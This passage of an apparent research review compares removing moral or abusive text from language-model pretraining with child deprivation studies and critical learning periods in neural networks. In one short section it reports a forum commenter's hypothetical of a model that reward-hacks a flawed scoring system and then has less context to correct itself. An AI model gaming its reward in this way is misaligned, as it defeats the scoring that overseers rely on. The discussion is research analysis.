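Leaving out abusive text made a model that behaved better at first but was harder to correct. An earlier study by Shayne Longpre and others, which Li and colleagues cite, found that filtering out toxic text also made models worse at recognising it. Both results fit the idea that a model needs examples of bad conduct to represent it as something distinct. They measure something closer to moral knowledge than to moral motivation, since a model that an engineer can easily steer away from insults won't necessarily choose to treat people any better.

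The finding may not hold for every kind of missing text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports that developers can still align a model on a subject after filtering that subject out of its training text. Removing a technical subject may have different effects from removing abusive language, which can appear in a conversation about anything.

A commenter replying to Tice and colleagues on the forum LessWrong raised a similar worry about filtering out text about AI, because that text contains most of the information about which AI actions people consider good or bad. The commenter's example is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. A model trained without any text about reward hacking would probably try it less often. But if it did find such a flaw and training reinforced the behaviour, it would have less context for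 correcting itself, and the commenter expects the resulting misbehaviour to spread further. The two-option test doesn't check this prediction.

### Models that stop at a date

A vintage model is a language model trained only on text written before a chosen date. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe the largest one they know of, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. The text comes from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They also trained a "modern twin" on recent web text, using the same architecture and amount of computation. The project's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, talkie-lm, offers the twin for controlled comparisons.

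Apart from text the filter missed, talkie's training data contains nothing about the American civil rights movement, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or the past ninety years of argument about marriage and sex. It still contains an enormous amount of moral text, because people before 1931 wrote constantly about duty, crime, charity and how to bring up children. Using a date cutoff to remove modern moral views in effect replaces one body of moral text with another.

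*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people imagine the past, includes moral verdicts from talkie. The researchers turned 12 old survey questions into unfinished sentences, such as one about a married woman taking a paid job when her husband can already support the household. They sampled answers from talkie and GPT-5.5, a modern OpenAI model, 25 times each and chose a typical one for each model. The two models' answers were on opposite sides for 10 of the 12 items. Talkie's answer on marriage between people of different races was that it is unsuccessful, because "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". Its answer on smacking a misbehaving child was that it is justifiable, because it prevents him from doing worse.

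Parts of these answers are repugnant, but like ordinary moral judgements, they consist of a verdict and a reason. Some of the morality is familiar too. When talkie defended the death penalty, it called murder a dreadful crime, which most opponents of the death penalty would accept. People who chatted with it noticed that it endorsed equality in the abstract but judged particular groups by a different standard, as plenty of people did in 1930. A person brought up in another culture would differ from us in much the same way. The children in the Romanian studies instead grew up overfriendly with strangers or awkward in conversation, and nothing suggests that they had absorbed another society's rules.

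The comparison has weaknesses, some of which Yakura and colleagues point out. They picked contested topics, and for some items they started from the questions on which public opinion had moved furthest. Ten disagreements out of 12 is therefore weak evidence of how far the two models differ on theft or broken promises. GPT-5.5 also differs from talkie in size and post-training, and often took a side only when the researchers forced it to. When they checked talkie against the oldest available polls, which date from after 1930, it matched the majority on 5 of 8 items, barely better than guessing. Even a survey from the right year would be an imperfect standard, because talkie learned from what literate people published and libraries kept, which is not the same as what most people believed.

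The obvious control is the modern twin, which would hold size and architecture constant. That comparison would still need care, because talkie scores lower on standard tests, and an odd moral answer from it could come from either the age of its training text or transcription errors. Questions about things unknown in 1930 account for roughly half the gap in test scores. Levine and colleagues suspect that much of the rest comes from differences in subject matter and from bad scanning. In their experiments, a model trained on conventional machine transcriptions of old books performed only 30% as well, for the same computation, as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%.

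Training after pretraining can also reintroduce modern norms. To make talkie conversational, Levine and colleagues first trained it on material from old books such as etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a current model from Anthropic, judge talkie's answers, and trained talkie towards the ones Claude preferred. Claude was rating how well talkie followed instructions, but this kind of training also passes on the judge's other preferences. A smaller version of talkie wrote in listicles after this stage. Talkie's judgements about women or punishment could shift in the same way, and that shift would be much harder to spot. *Time Machine Experiments* describes its talkie both as instruction-tuned and as having no instruction tuning, so it is hard to tell whether this stage affected the verdicts.

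Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tried to keep modern influence out of post-training. Their TypewriterLM has 7.24 billion parameters and learned from 54 billion tokens of English written between 1700 and 1913, nearly all of it from books. In post-training, each answer it learned from could use only words from a particular old passage and a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". They argue that asking a modern model to imitate old language isn't enough, because its habits still show in its word choice even when it avoids modern facts. But Claude wrote the questions for their first thousand examples, and a language model helped decide which answers to keep. A modern model can favour some old opinions over others even when the answers contain no modern words.

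It is hard to exclude all text written after a given date from a corpus. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) set out to train a classical Chinese model on nothing composed after 1840, but the digital collections give no publication dates. He first dated each book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This method mistook the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, for the sixth-century Liang dynasty, and let in his collected works. Liu then re-dated more than 9,000 books and deleted suspicious paragraphs. When he checked for signs of later writing that his rules had not used, he still found at least four books that were probably written after 1840, and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. Talkie, which was also meant to exclude later text, can still produce some information about the Second World War.

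### Why moral text is hard to find

Moral content is much harder to identify than a document's date, because most of it is in documents that aren't about morality. The sentence "After he had taken the money from his grandmother's purse, he couldn't look her in the eye" contains no moral vocabulary, so a filter that searched for words like "wrong" or "ought" would keep it. But to give "eye" a high probability, a model has to learn a connection between stealing from someone who trusts you and being ashamed to face them. Obituaries, match reports and restaurant reviews are full of similar connections. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) explains this by arguing that authors mostly write what their readers will find morally acceptable, so the patterns in their text carry values even when the subject isn't ethics.

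Evidence that models learn moral structure from ordinary prediction goes back at least to *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2021). That study examined how BERT, an early language model, represented various actions. The representations differed mainly along a line from things people think one should do to things they think one shouldn't, with "kill people" at the far end.

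*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* used larger models and drew finer distinctions, separating five kinds of moral concern, such as care and loyalty. For each kind, the researchers took the model's average internal activity on scenarios about that concern and subtracted its average on other scenarios. They checked the resulting directions against Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern. When they pushed a model's activity along one of the directions, its moral answers shifted predictably, so the directions reflect more than differences in vocabulary.

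In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained a separate simple classifier for each of six moral concerns and measured the angles between the directions the classifiers found. The directions were distinct but related, and they reached this arrangement early in pretraining, well before the classifiers reached their best accuracy. Reblitz-Richardson found no sign that the directions fall into the two groups moral psychologists would expect, although the test was too weak to rule out such a grouping. The paper concludes that the arrangement reflects the statistics of the corpus.

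Models also have some ability to judge cases before post-training. Base models did poorly when Alizadeh and colleagues asked them directly for moral verdicts. When the researchers searched for the most coherent set of verdicts, agreement with human answers on everyday cases rose from 65% to 86% for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and from 67% to 96% for a Mistral model. The same two models reached only 60% on questions about which of two outcomes was more pleasant. A model may therefore pick up common verdicts from text more easily than it learns to weigh consequences.

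Theory of mind is less reliable in language models. Researchers often test it with false-belief stories, in which someone doesn't know that an object has moved and the reader has to say where she will look for it. According to *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026), the open model OLMo 2 did better than chance on these stories only after training on about 12.5% of its pretraining data. Its success also depended on the phrasing, and it could fail when a story stated a character's true belief outright. The study warns against concluding that more text will automatically produce theory of mind.

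Much of what looks like a moral faculty in a language model may be a general ability to tell good from bad. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* located the components that most affect whether a model calls a morally good or bad act "good" or "bad" when the question does not include the word "morally". Switching them off removed 30% of the gap between the model's scores for good and bad acts. It also removed 35% of the gap for pairs about other norms and 30% for purely descriptive pairs, compared with 3 to 4% when the researchers switched off components at random. If so, a model trained without any moral passages might still learn a good part of moral judgement from other text, such as film reviews and repair manuals.

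### The experiment nobody has run

In February 2025, *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* still listed testing which kinds of pretraining text improve theory of mind as a future experiment. A corresponding experiment for moral text would first have to define which text counts as moral. A narrow filter would delete explicit moral discussion, such as sermons, advice columns, philosophy and arguments about who was in the wrong. A wider one would also delete descriptions of people praising, blaming, thanking or apologising. The widest would delete every account of people dealing with one another.

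Moral structure appears early and is widely spread, so the narrow filter would probably do little to a model's moral knowledge. The widest filter might well reduce it a lot, but it would also remove most fiction, history, journalism and conversation. A model trained on the remaining proofs, parts lists and chemical tables would fail moral tests simply because it could barely follow the stories in them. The middle filter looks most informative. Testing it would require a control model that had lost an equal amount of other text of similar difficulty, and a reading comprehension test alongside the moral ones.

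Researchers would also need broader measures than those used so far. Tice and colleagues used a two-option question about an AI's conduct, and Li and colleagues used a toxicity score. Neither can show whether a model trained with social text removed would blame someone for an innocent accident, as the boys in Cali tended to. Researchers would need to give the model the same four versions of a story that the boys read, which vary harm and intention separately, and add a task in which telling the truth puts the model at a disadvantage.

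Talkie and its modern twin are both public, so anyone could run a smaller test now by giving the two base models the same moral questions, including uncontroversial ones about theft, promises and accidents, with no post-training and no modern judge. This would show how much of a model's morality changes when it trains on moral text from another era, but not what happens when it trains on none.

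## Missing input and damage to the learner

People who reject the comparison between children and models often start by claiming that neglect injures a child, whereas missing text only leaves a model uninformed.

The argument depends on distinguishing two things that experience can do for a learner. It can supply content, such as a language. A child who never hears Portuguese won't speak it, but she can still learn it later and is no worse at arithmetic. Experience can also preserve the ability to learn. *Can Children Catch up from the Consequences of Undernourishment* gives the example of a baby with a severe hearing impairment. The part of the brain that processes sound needs sound to develop properly, so a baby who hears nothing in her first year risks permanent hearing loss even if doctors later repair the original fault.

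If a learner lacks only content, she should learn it at a normal rate once someone provides it, and she should learn unrelated things normally too. If her ability to learn is damaged, later teaching should work poorly, and she should also struggle with tasks unrelated to the missing experience. The same experience can both supply content and develop the ability to learn. Conversation, for example, teaches a child words and gives her practice in paying attention.

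### What else the orphanages took away

Many children in Romanian orphanages had too little food and too little company, and either could have affected their brains. Mackes, Golm and colleagues (2020), in *Early childhood deprivation is associated with alterations in adult brain structure*, scanned 67 of the Romanian adoptees and 21 of the UK adoptees as young adults. Total brain volume was 8.57% lower in the Romanian group, and each extra month in an institution was associated with a further reduction of about 3 cubic centimetres.

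It is unclear how much of this was due to food. Weight at adoption did not significantly predict adult brain volume, and adjusting for it did not change the main result. But the association only just missed significance (p = 0.06), and nobody had measured the children's diet directly. *Emotional Deprivation in Children* discusses 65 other adopted children, mostly from Romanian orphanages, who had lost about one month of growth for every three months they stayed. They were short for their age but of normal weight for their length. This counts against a purely nutritional explanation, though long underfeeding can also leave a child short and well proportioned. Neglect can slow growth by itself. *The Impact of Nutritional Status and Longitudinal Recovery* cites evidence that it reversibly suppresses growth hormone, even in some children who have enough to eat.

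A difference on a brain scan isn't necessarily an injury. Smaller total brain volume statistically accounted for the Romanian group's lower IQ and part of its excess of ADHD symptoms. But one region of the temporal lobe was larger than expected for the size of the brain, and people with a larger region had fewer ADHD symptoms. Mackes and colleagues suggest that this change was compensatory.

An institution might also alter the learner through stress. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* reports that children in Bucharest who had spent a long time in institutions showed a muted hormonal and nervous response to stressful laboratory tasks. Children whom the trial had assigned to foster care responded much more like children who had always lived with families, especially if they had moved before age two. The children assigned to usual care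 also seemed more vulnerable to later misfortune. Those who had been through more stressful events by age twelve had more behaviour problems at sixteen, but the foster care group showed no such link.

Other studies are less consistent. *Early childhood deprivation and the impact of negative life events* looked for the same vulnerability in the English and Romanian adoptees, measuring depression and anxiety. Bereavements and most other bad events affected the long-stay adoptees no more than the rest, and only trouble with peers affected them more. *Early childhood stress responses to psychosocial stressors* reviewed four studies of stress hormones in adopted and institutionalised children. These studies reported two findings of raised responses, five of blunted responses and six of no difference.

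The most direct evidence that institutions impair learning itself comes from Sheridan, McLaughlin and colleagues (2018), in *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression*. They had 136 young adolescents from the Bucharest project play two computer games. By then, the usual-care group had spent an average of 44% of their lives in institutions, and the foster care group an average of 15%.

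In the first game, a cartoon piñata appeared with up to four stars, and a child who pressed the space bar in time won the stars, which counted towards a $10 prize. Most children did better when more stars were at stake, but the usual-care children improved less than the foster care children, who did as well as children brought up in families. In the second game, the child pressed the key that matched a number on the screen. Some blocks used random numbers, and others repeated a ten-number sequence. Again, the repeated sequence improved the usual-care children's accuracy less than the foster care children's, though foster care closed only part of the gap with family-reared children.

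Neither game has any social content, so a lack of teaching about friendship can't explain a child's low score. Sheridan and colleagues suggest that a baby normally learns from her caregivers that her actions have predictable results, such as someone coming when she cries. In an institution this happens far less often, so she gets less practice in learning what leads to what. The piñata game is the less certain measure, because a child who didn't care much about stars would get the same low score as one who was slow to learn their value.

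The study also found that children who picked up the number pattern better had better relationships with other children, according to their teachers. Sheridan and colleagues conclude that impaired pattern learning is one route from institutional care to trouble with peers. This part of the argument is weaker, because foster care improved pattern learning without improving peer relationships. On a scale from 1 to 4, teachers rated peer relationships at 3.22 for the usual-care children, 3.23 for the foster care children and 3.71 for family-reared children. Either something else about foster care cancelled out the benefit, or children who are good at patterns tend to get on well with others for some other reason.

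Even so, the randomised comparison makes it likely that institutions weakened at least one basic form of learning. If weaker learning contributed to the children's social problems, those problems were worse than missing social information alone would have caused, and they give little reason to expect similar problems in a model that has merely never seen the relevant text.

### Four adults without a shared language

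The closest human counterpart to a clean data ablation would be someone who was well fed, loved and busy among other people but cut off from one kind of information. Some deaf people in Nicaragua nearly fit this description. Their hearing families don't sign, they live too far from a school for the deaf or can't afford one, and they can't hear the Spanish around them. They communicate in homesign, a system of gestures that each of them invented. Their relatives use the gestures only with them and never fully master the system.

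Gagne and Coppola tested four such homesigners, aged 26 to 35, in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* (2017). They say the four mix readily with friends and strangers and show none of the difficulties typical of autism. One comparison group was deaf people who, as children, had helped create Nicaraguan Sign Language, which arose around 1980 after a school in Managua brought deaf children together. The other was hearing Spanish speakers who had barely attended school.

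Three of the tasks were about what can be seen. In one, the experimenter held up a card with a cat on one side and a cap on the other, and the participant had to say which picture the experimenter could see. In another, a toy stood on a turntable between them, and the participant picked the photograph that showed it from the experimenter's side. In the third, the experimenter took an instant photograph of a toy duck on a chair, laid the photograph face down, replaced the duck with a truck and asked what the photograph would show.

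The last task tested whether the participants could predict the behaviour of someone with a false belief, without requiring them to follow a story. Each participant chose the best of three plates, holding one, two and four biscuits, and then found that the four biscuits were fakes. The participant won money for correctly predicting which plate a newcomer would choose. In a second version, a matchbox turned out to hold a key, and the participant had to predict whether the newcomer would pair the box with something to light or with a lock.

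| | Homesigners | First signers of Nicaraguan Sign Language | Unschooled Spanish speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Average years of schooling | 0.5 | 10.5 | 0.4 |
| Knew which picture the other person saw | all | all | all |
| Knew what the photograph would show | all | all | all |
| Predicted the choice of fake biscuits | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Predicted the mistake about the matchbox | 0 | 1 | 3 |

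The groups did not differ significantly on the turntable task either. The homesigners understood that someone else could see something different from what they saw, but none of them predicted that the newcomer would be fooled. They always chose the plate with two real biscuits over the plate with one, so they were neither guessing nor forgetting what they had found out. Once the newcomer had also discovered the trick, everyone predicted the newcomer's next choice correctly.

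This is a much narrower difficulty than those of the Romanian adoptees, and it affected something that people mostly learn about through talk. You can see that a friend is looking at a matchbox, but not that she thinks it contains matches. De Villiers and de Villiers (2025), in *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning*, argue that children are helped by sentences that can be true while containing a false statement. For example, "Miriam said that she baked the bread" can be true even if Miriam baked nothing. A child who has mastered such sentences can use them to represent another person's false belief. They point to earlier work in Nicaragua in which signers who could express the content of someone's thoughts in this way passed a nonverbal false-belief test, and signers who couldn't failed it even as adults.

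Four homesigners are too few to support a strong conclusion. Half of the 14 people in the comparison groups passed the biscuit task. If each homesigner had the same even chance of passing, all four would fail about one time in 16. Only four of the 14 passed the matchbox task, and at that rate all four homesigners would fail about one time in four. The homesigners lacked schooling as well as language. Schooling can't be essential, since some of the unschooled Spanish speakers passed, but too few people passed overall to show how much it helps.

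Begby (2023), in *Theory of mind deficits in language delayed deaf subjects*, objects to this whole line of research. False-belief tests matter only as evidence of how well people understand one another, and Begby argues that extensive observation of language-delayed deaf people shows them managing activities that plainly require such understanding. When test results conflict with everyday behavior, he sees no reason to trust the test. Using a hearing experimenter may also have affected the results. Gagne and Coppola acknowledge that deaf people often find that hearing people know things deaf people don't, and may come to assume that a hearing person already knows about the key. But this doesn't easily explain why the same people did so well when asked what the experimenter could see.

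Someone who can't work out that another person was mistaken would probably find it hard to excuse an accident, as the boys in Cali did, but the study did not test the homesigners' moral judgement.

### Deaf children who learn to sign late

Many more studies have tested deaf children whose access to language was late or poor. Deafness itself doesn't seem to hold them back. *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* (Meristo and Surian, 2025) describes a comparison by Candida Peterson and Michael Siegal that used three false-belief tasks. Deaf children with a signing deaf relative at home passed an average of 2.73 tasks at an average age of ten. Late-signing deaf children from hearing families passed only 1.44 at an average age of nine, fewer than hearing children half their age.

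The effects of teaching suggest that these late signers struggled largely because they lacked content, not because a shortage of language had impaired their ability to learn. One experiment in Meristo and Surian's review tested a six-week course that used cartoon thought bubbles to show what characters believed. The study included 43 deaf children of hearing parents, aged 5 to 13. Those who took the course raised their average false-belief score from 1.15 to 2.08 out of 3, while the control groups hardly improved. College students with hearing loss improved after four sessions of discussing what characters in stories were thinking, including on silent animations that the course had not covered. Age also helps. In *The development of theory of mind in deaf children*, Russell, Hosie and colleagues found that deaf 13- to 16-year-olds passed a false-belief test significantly more often than younger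 deaf children, and concluded that the children were delayed.

Other evidence suggests an effect on the learner. In several studies, deaf children who were not native signers did worse than hearing children on measures of executive function, while native signers did as well as hearing children. Early language may therefore strengthen general mental skills that a false-belief test also requires. But de Villiers and de Villiers cite a study in which deaf children brought up with spoken language matched their hearing peers on executive function and still lagged on false beliefs, even when the test used very little language. Weak executive function can't fully explain those children's lag.

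Deaf people who learn to sign early do not always score better on theory-of-mind tasks. In Estonia, native signers at schools that taught in both sign and speech scored 82% on a set of these tasks, the same as hearing children. Native signers at schools that taught only through speech scored 56%, no better than late signers. Learning to sign early evidently wasn't enough without continued conversation. In another study, the age at which deaf college students learned to sign did not predict their scores, although only nine were native signers and the test probably depended on written English.

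Meristo and Surian suggest that some of deaf children's delay on theory-of-mind tasks could be due to whatever caused the deafness. Blind children often do badly on these tasks too, and for years researchers attributed this to what the children couldn't see. A 2014 study compared children whose blindness came from a fault in the nervous system with those whose blindness came from a fault elsewhere in the eye. Only the first group was delayed, even though both had missed the same visual experience. No one has made the equivalent comparison in deaf children. The success of native signers would count against this explanation unless their deafness tends to have different causes from that of the delayed children, and inherited deafness is more common in deaf families.

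### A model without medicine

A language model is in almost the opposite position to a homesigner, since it has abundant language and no social contact. But its developers can remove one subject from the training data and test how the model does on everything else. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, the researchers removed medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, which their models were too small to have. A classifier marked each medical token in a corpus of educational web pages. In one version, the model could still read the marked tokens as context but did not learn to predict them. In a stricter version, a blank placeholder replaced them.

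Filtering single tokens removes less useful text than filtering whole documents. An article about growing vegetables in water might mention salmonella once. A token filter can remove the words about disease and leave the rest, while a document filter has to keep or discard the whole article. When the researchers compared models that were equally bad at predicting medical text, those trained with token filtering were better than those trained with document filtering at predicting text about biology, the subject closest to medicine.

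Token filtering worked very well. The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With whole-document filtering, the gap in computation was only about thirtyfold. The token-filtered model scored near chance on questions from two medical exams, and its free-form answers to health questions were ten to twenty times less correct than the unfiltered model's. One model wrote that bone cysts are "a type of bacteria" and then kept repeating the word "bacteria". Performance fell slightly in biology but did not fall in other sciences or in non-scientific subjects.

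This looks like missing content by both of the signs described earlier, since the problem barely spread and later teaching worked. To see how easily someone could restore the dangerous knowledge, the researchers trained the filtered models on medical articles. The models caught up with the unfiltered one at predicting such text, though this took considerable training. The researchers compared this with unlearning, in which developers train a finished model to scramble what it knows about a subject. At the largest size, a model that had never seen the medical tokens needed about thirteen times as much text to catch up as one that had learned medicine and then unlearned it.

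This doesn't prove that the filtered model was undamaged, because the experiment tested relearning only on the missing subject. A stricter test, similar to the number game in Bucharest, would teach the filtered and unfiltered models something new to both, such as an invented language, and compare how quickly they learned it.

The researchers also tested whether a developer could still control how a model behaves on a subject filtered out of its training data. They trained the models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests. The model trained with placeholders refused about twice as many health questions as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

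This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that a model trained without abusive text is harder to correct. The filtering study offers a plausible explanation. A model that has never learned medical words can recognise a health question by its unfamiliarity, which is enough for it to refuse. Abuse is harder to recognise because it uses ordinary words in a cruel way. In a further test that supported this explanation, simple classifiers reading the filtered models' internal activity could tell medical text from other text almost as well as those reading the unfiltered model's, but they struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease.

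For values, the finer distinction matters more. A model trained without moral text might learn to recognise moral questions and decline to answer them, but it would still need to distinguish an accident from an attempt to harm, and a promise from a threat. "Aligned on the missing subject" means fairly little here, because an assistant that can refuse to discuss bone cysts still has to treat its user in some way.

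### Networks that stop learning

A neural network can become worse at learning anything new, though missing text may not cause this. Machine-learning researchers call it "loss of plasticity". Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues demonstrated it in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) by training a network on a long series of small tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of object apart in photographs. The tasks did not get harder, but accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% by the two-thousandth. A linear network can do about as well, which means the deep network's extra layers had stopped helping.

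Part of the reason is that units in such a network can stop learning. A common type of unit adds up its weighted inputs to get a number z and outputs max(0, z). If earlier training has pushed its weights so far that z is negative for every input, the unit always outputs zero. Small changes to its weights then make no difference to the result, so the training procedure has no signal for adjusting them, and the unit keeps outputting zero. Dohare and colleagues also found that weights kept growing and that the remaining units came to duplicate one another. They largely prevented the decline by continually resetting a tiny fraction of the least useful units to fresh random values, which no one can do for a child.

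Here the learner does deteriorate while performing unrelated tasks. But the cause is too much training on a succession of different things, which is the opposite of deprivation. Pretraining a language model is also a milder case, because developers normally mix the documents together instead of presenting one subject after another.

Something comparable can still happen to language models. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Jacob Springer, Sachin Goyal and colleagues compared versions of a one-billion-parameter model pretrained on different amounts of data. After the same training to follow instructions, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on standard tests than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Longer pretraining had made the model's parameters more sensitive, so later changes to them disrupted more of what the model had already learned.

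A developer who leaves moral text out of pretraining and adds it at the end therefore faces a different problem from the adoptive parents of a neglected child. The trillions of tokens of other text that the model learned from in the meantime may have made it harder to teach, but the gap itself probably hasn't harmed it.

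## Sensitive periods in children and in networks

Leaving moral text out of early training may not damage a model, but the model might still need that text by a certain point, as Aydin and colleagues fear. The usual reply is that models have no sensitive periods.

### Three reasons why timing can matter

Suppose a girl moves from Lisbon to Helsinki at fourteen and never speaks Finnish like a native. Maturation could explain this, if her brain became less changeable at about that age on a biological schedule, regardless of her experience. Entrenchment could also explain it, if fourteen years of learning and speaking Portuguese shaped the circuits she uses for speech so thoroughly that they no longer change easily.

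An order effect is more ordinary and involves no loss of the ability to learn. A student who revises chemistry on Monday and history on Tuesday will probably do better at history when tested on Wednesday. If she swapped the days, she would probably do better at chemistry.

If maturation sets the deadline for learning, the deadline should fall at about the same age regardless of the learner's experience. If entrenchment sets it, a learner who has had little to learn from should remain able to learn for longer. An order effect sets no deadline, because a learner who gets the missing material late can make up for the delay with more of it.

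Nelson and colleagues, following the neurobiologist Eric Knudsen, also distinguish sensitive periods from critical periods, in which missing an experience changes the brain irreversibly. Ducklings, for example, follow whatever moves near them just after hatching, and if nothing does, they don't learn to follow a bird that appears later. Nelson and colleagues think nearly all the human findings reflect sensitive periods, in which recovery is difficult but possible.

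### The step at six months

*Severe psychosocial deprivation in early childhood is associated with increased DNA methylation* explains that the English and Romanian Adoptees study recruited children by age at adoption. Roughly a third of the Romanian children were under 6 months old, a third were between 6 and 24 months, and a third were older. Almost all the lasting problems were in the two older groups.

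*Early childhood deprivation and the impact of negative life events* reports that rates of disorder and impairment did not increase further after six months in the orphanage. A child who left at forty months was apparently no more likely to have these problems than one who left at eight months. Brain volume, however, was lower with each extra month.

The age at which the sudden step occurs seems to depend on the orphanage. *The impact of early life experiences on inhibitory control and working memory* puts it at about 6 months for Romanian children and 18 months for Russian children, and attributes the difference to the severity of the conditions. The Romanian result alone could suggest a window that closes at six months, because babies normally form their first selective attachments at seven to nine months, and a child adopted before then could do this on the usual schedule with her new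 parents. But a purely biological schedule would put the step at the same age in both countries. It seems more likely that an infant can withstand a certain amount of deprivation and reaches the limit sooner in a worse institution.

The adoptee study can't show whether the limit is an amount of deprivation or an age. The children entered institutions soon after birth, and Rodriguez-Perez and colleagues calculated the duration of deprivation from each child's age on arrival in the UK, so "more than six months of deprivation" and "still deprived after six months of age" describe the same children. Ho and King (2021), in *Mechanisms of neuroplasticity linking early adversity to depression*, acknowledge that timing and duration are hard to separate in both this study and the Bucharest project.

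Researchers could separate the effects of age and length of stay if some children had spent only their first year in an institution and others only their second. *The impact of early life experiences on inhibitory control and working memory* mentions evidence that the long-term consequences are worse the earlier a child enters, but children who enter earlier may also stay longer.

Nelson and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers removed the mother from an infant monkey's social group one week, one month or three months after birth. The earlier they removed her, the more disturbed the infant's behaviour became, and many of the abnormalities lasted into adulthood. The groups differed by less than three months in total time without a mother, so the infant's age at separation probably mattered more than how long it went without her. But in older work by Harry Harlow and colleagues,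 time with younger monkeys appeared to reverse many of the effects of early separation.

### Age at placement in Bucharest

The Bucharest project moved 68 children into foster care between the ages of 6 and 30 months, which let Nelson and colleagues look for an age after which the move helped less. The table shows some of the cut-offs they report.

| Outcome | Foster care helped most if it began before |
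|---|---|
| Repetitive movements | 12 months |
| Speaking and understanding language | 15 months |
| Teacher-rated social skills at age 8 | 20 months |
| Security of attachment | 24 months |
| IQ at four and a half | 24 months |
| Stress hormone response at age 12 | 24 months |

These cut-offs are evidence against a general sensitive period that closes at six months. No child in the foster group moved before that age, yet foster care helped, and it improved some outcomes more when it began at 15 months than at 28. It also reduced psychiatric symptoms, but with no sign that age at placement mattered. Social behaviour is harder to classify because teachers' ratings of social skills have a cut-off, but Nelson and colleagues list competence with peers among the outcomes without one.

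The project randomly chose which children went to foster care, but not when they went. A child who moved at 28 months was older when the trial began, and had usually spent longer in an institution, than a child who moved at ten months. The comparison between early and late placement is therefore observational. The exact cut-off ages also deserve little weight, because there were only 68 children and the cut-off differed for each outcome.

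Some timing effects disappeared as the children grew up. At four and a half, children placed in foster care before 24 months had higher IQs than those placed later, but by ages eight and twelve this difference was gone. The foster care group as a whole still scored higher than the usual-care group. Nelson and colleagues suggest that the later-placed children may have caught up, perhaps because deprivation itself had kept the sensitive period open for longer. If so, a fixed maturational schedule can't fully explain when the period closes.

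Children who leave an institution earlier do better on many outcomes, but we can't tell from the human studies how much of this is due to maturation, entrenchment or the total amount of deprivation. None of the cut-offs is for a moral outcome, so they give us no deadline for learning values that we could apply to a model.

### Blurred pictures and random noise

Neural networks allow a cleaner test because nothing in them matures. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, trained a network to recognise objects in photographs 32 pixels square. To imitate a cataract, they shrank each picture to 8 pixels square and enlarged it again, which destroyed the fine detail. After some number of epochs, or passes through the training set, they switched to clear pictures and trained for another 160 epochs. Every network was therefore trained on clear pictures for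 at least as long as a network that was never given blurred ones.

If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never fully recovered, and in the worst cases its error rate was three times as high. A 40-epoch blur did the most harm when it began around epoch 30, while the network was still improving quickly, and little or none when it began late in training. Kittens with one eye covered for ten to twelve days show a similar rise and fall in vulnerability with age.

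As training goes on, developers usually lower the learning rate, which controls how much each batch of data changes the network. That could make a network less able to recover when the correction comes late. But when Achille and colleagues held the learning rate constant, the effect remained, though it unfolded more slowly. It also appeared in other kinds of network and with a different training algorithm.

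To find out what had become fixed, they measured how strongly the network's answers depended on its weights, the adjustable numbers on its connections. If p(y|x) is the probability the network gives to label y for picture x, the measure is

tr(F) = average of ‖∇ log p(y|x)‖²,

where ∇ is the slope with respect to the weights and the average runs over pictures and over labels drawn from the network's own predictions. A large value means that small changes to the weights change the answers a lot. The measure rose quickly early in training and then fell, and vulnerability to blur followed the same curve.

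Blur also changed the relative importance of the network's layers. In a normally trained network the middle layers mattered most, but in one trained on blurred pictures the top layer did, because the detail that lower layers normally pick out was missing. When the researchers removed the blur early, the network reorganised and the middle layers became the most important, but when they removed it late, the balance between layers barely changed. The network had become entrenched, meaning that what it had already learned prevented it from using better data.

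Not every early deficit had this effect. Networks that began with upside-down pictures or scrambled labels soon recovered. Replacing the pictures with random noise did less lasting harm than blurring them, even though noise contains no information about objects. Achille and colleagues explain that blurred pictures falsely teach the network that images have no fine structure. They compare training on noise to rearing an animal in the dark, which can lengthen its critical period and leave it less impaired than an animal raised in the light with a visual deficit.

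It isn't obvious which of these deficits a corpus without moral text would resemble. Deleting documents removes input, as darkness does, but the model would still train on everything else. If the remaining stories never showed anyone apologising or blaming anyone, it would learn that people don't, which is closer to blur. A filter that removed only sermons and philosophy would probably resemble neither.

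### Why early learning can block later learning

In *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023) found the same kind of effect in deep linear networks, which are simple enough to analyse with equations. Each layer only multiplies its input by a table of numbers, so no unit can get stuck at zero the way units in ordinary networks can.

Their network had two pathways, a and b, like two eyes feeding one brain. Suppose that a feature of the data needs a total strength S, and that the pathways currently supply K(a) and K(b). Training changes the last layer of pathway b, whose strength is p, at the rate

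τ dp/dt = q^(D−1) × (S − K(a) − K(b)),

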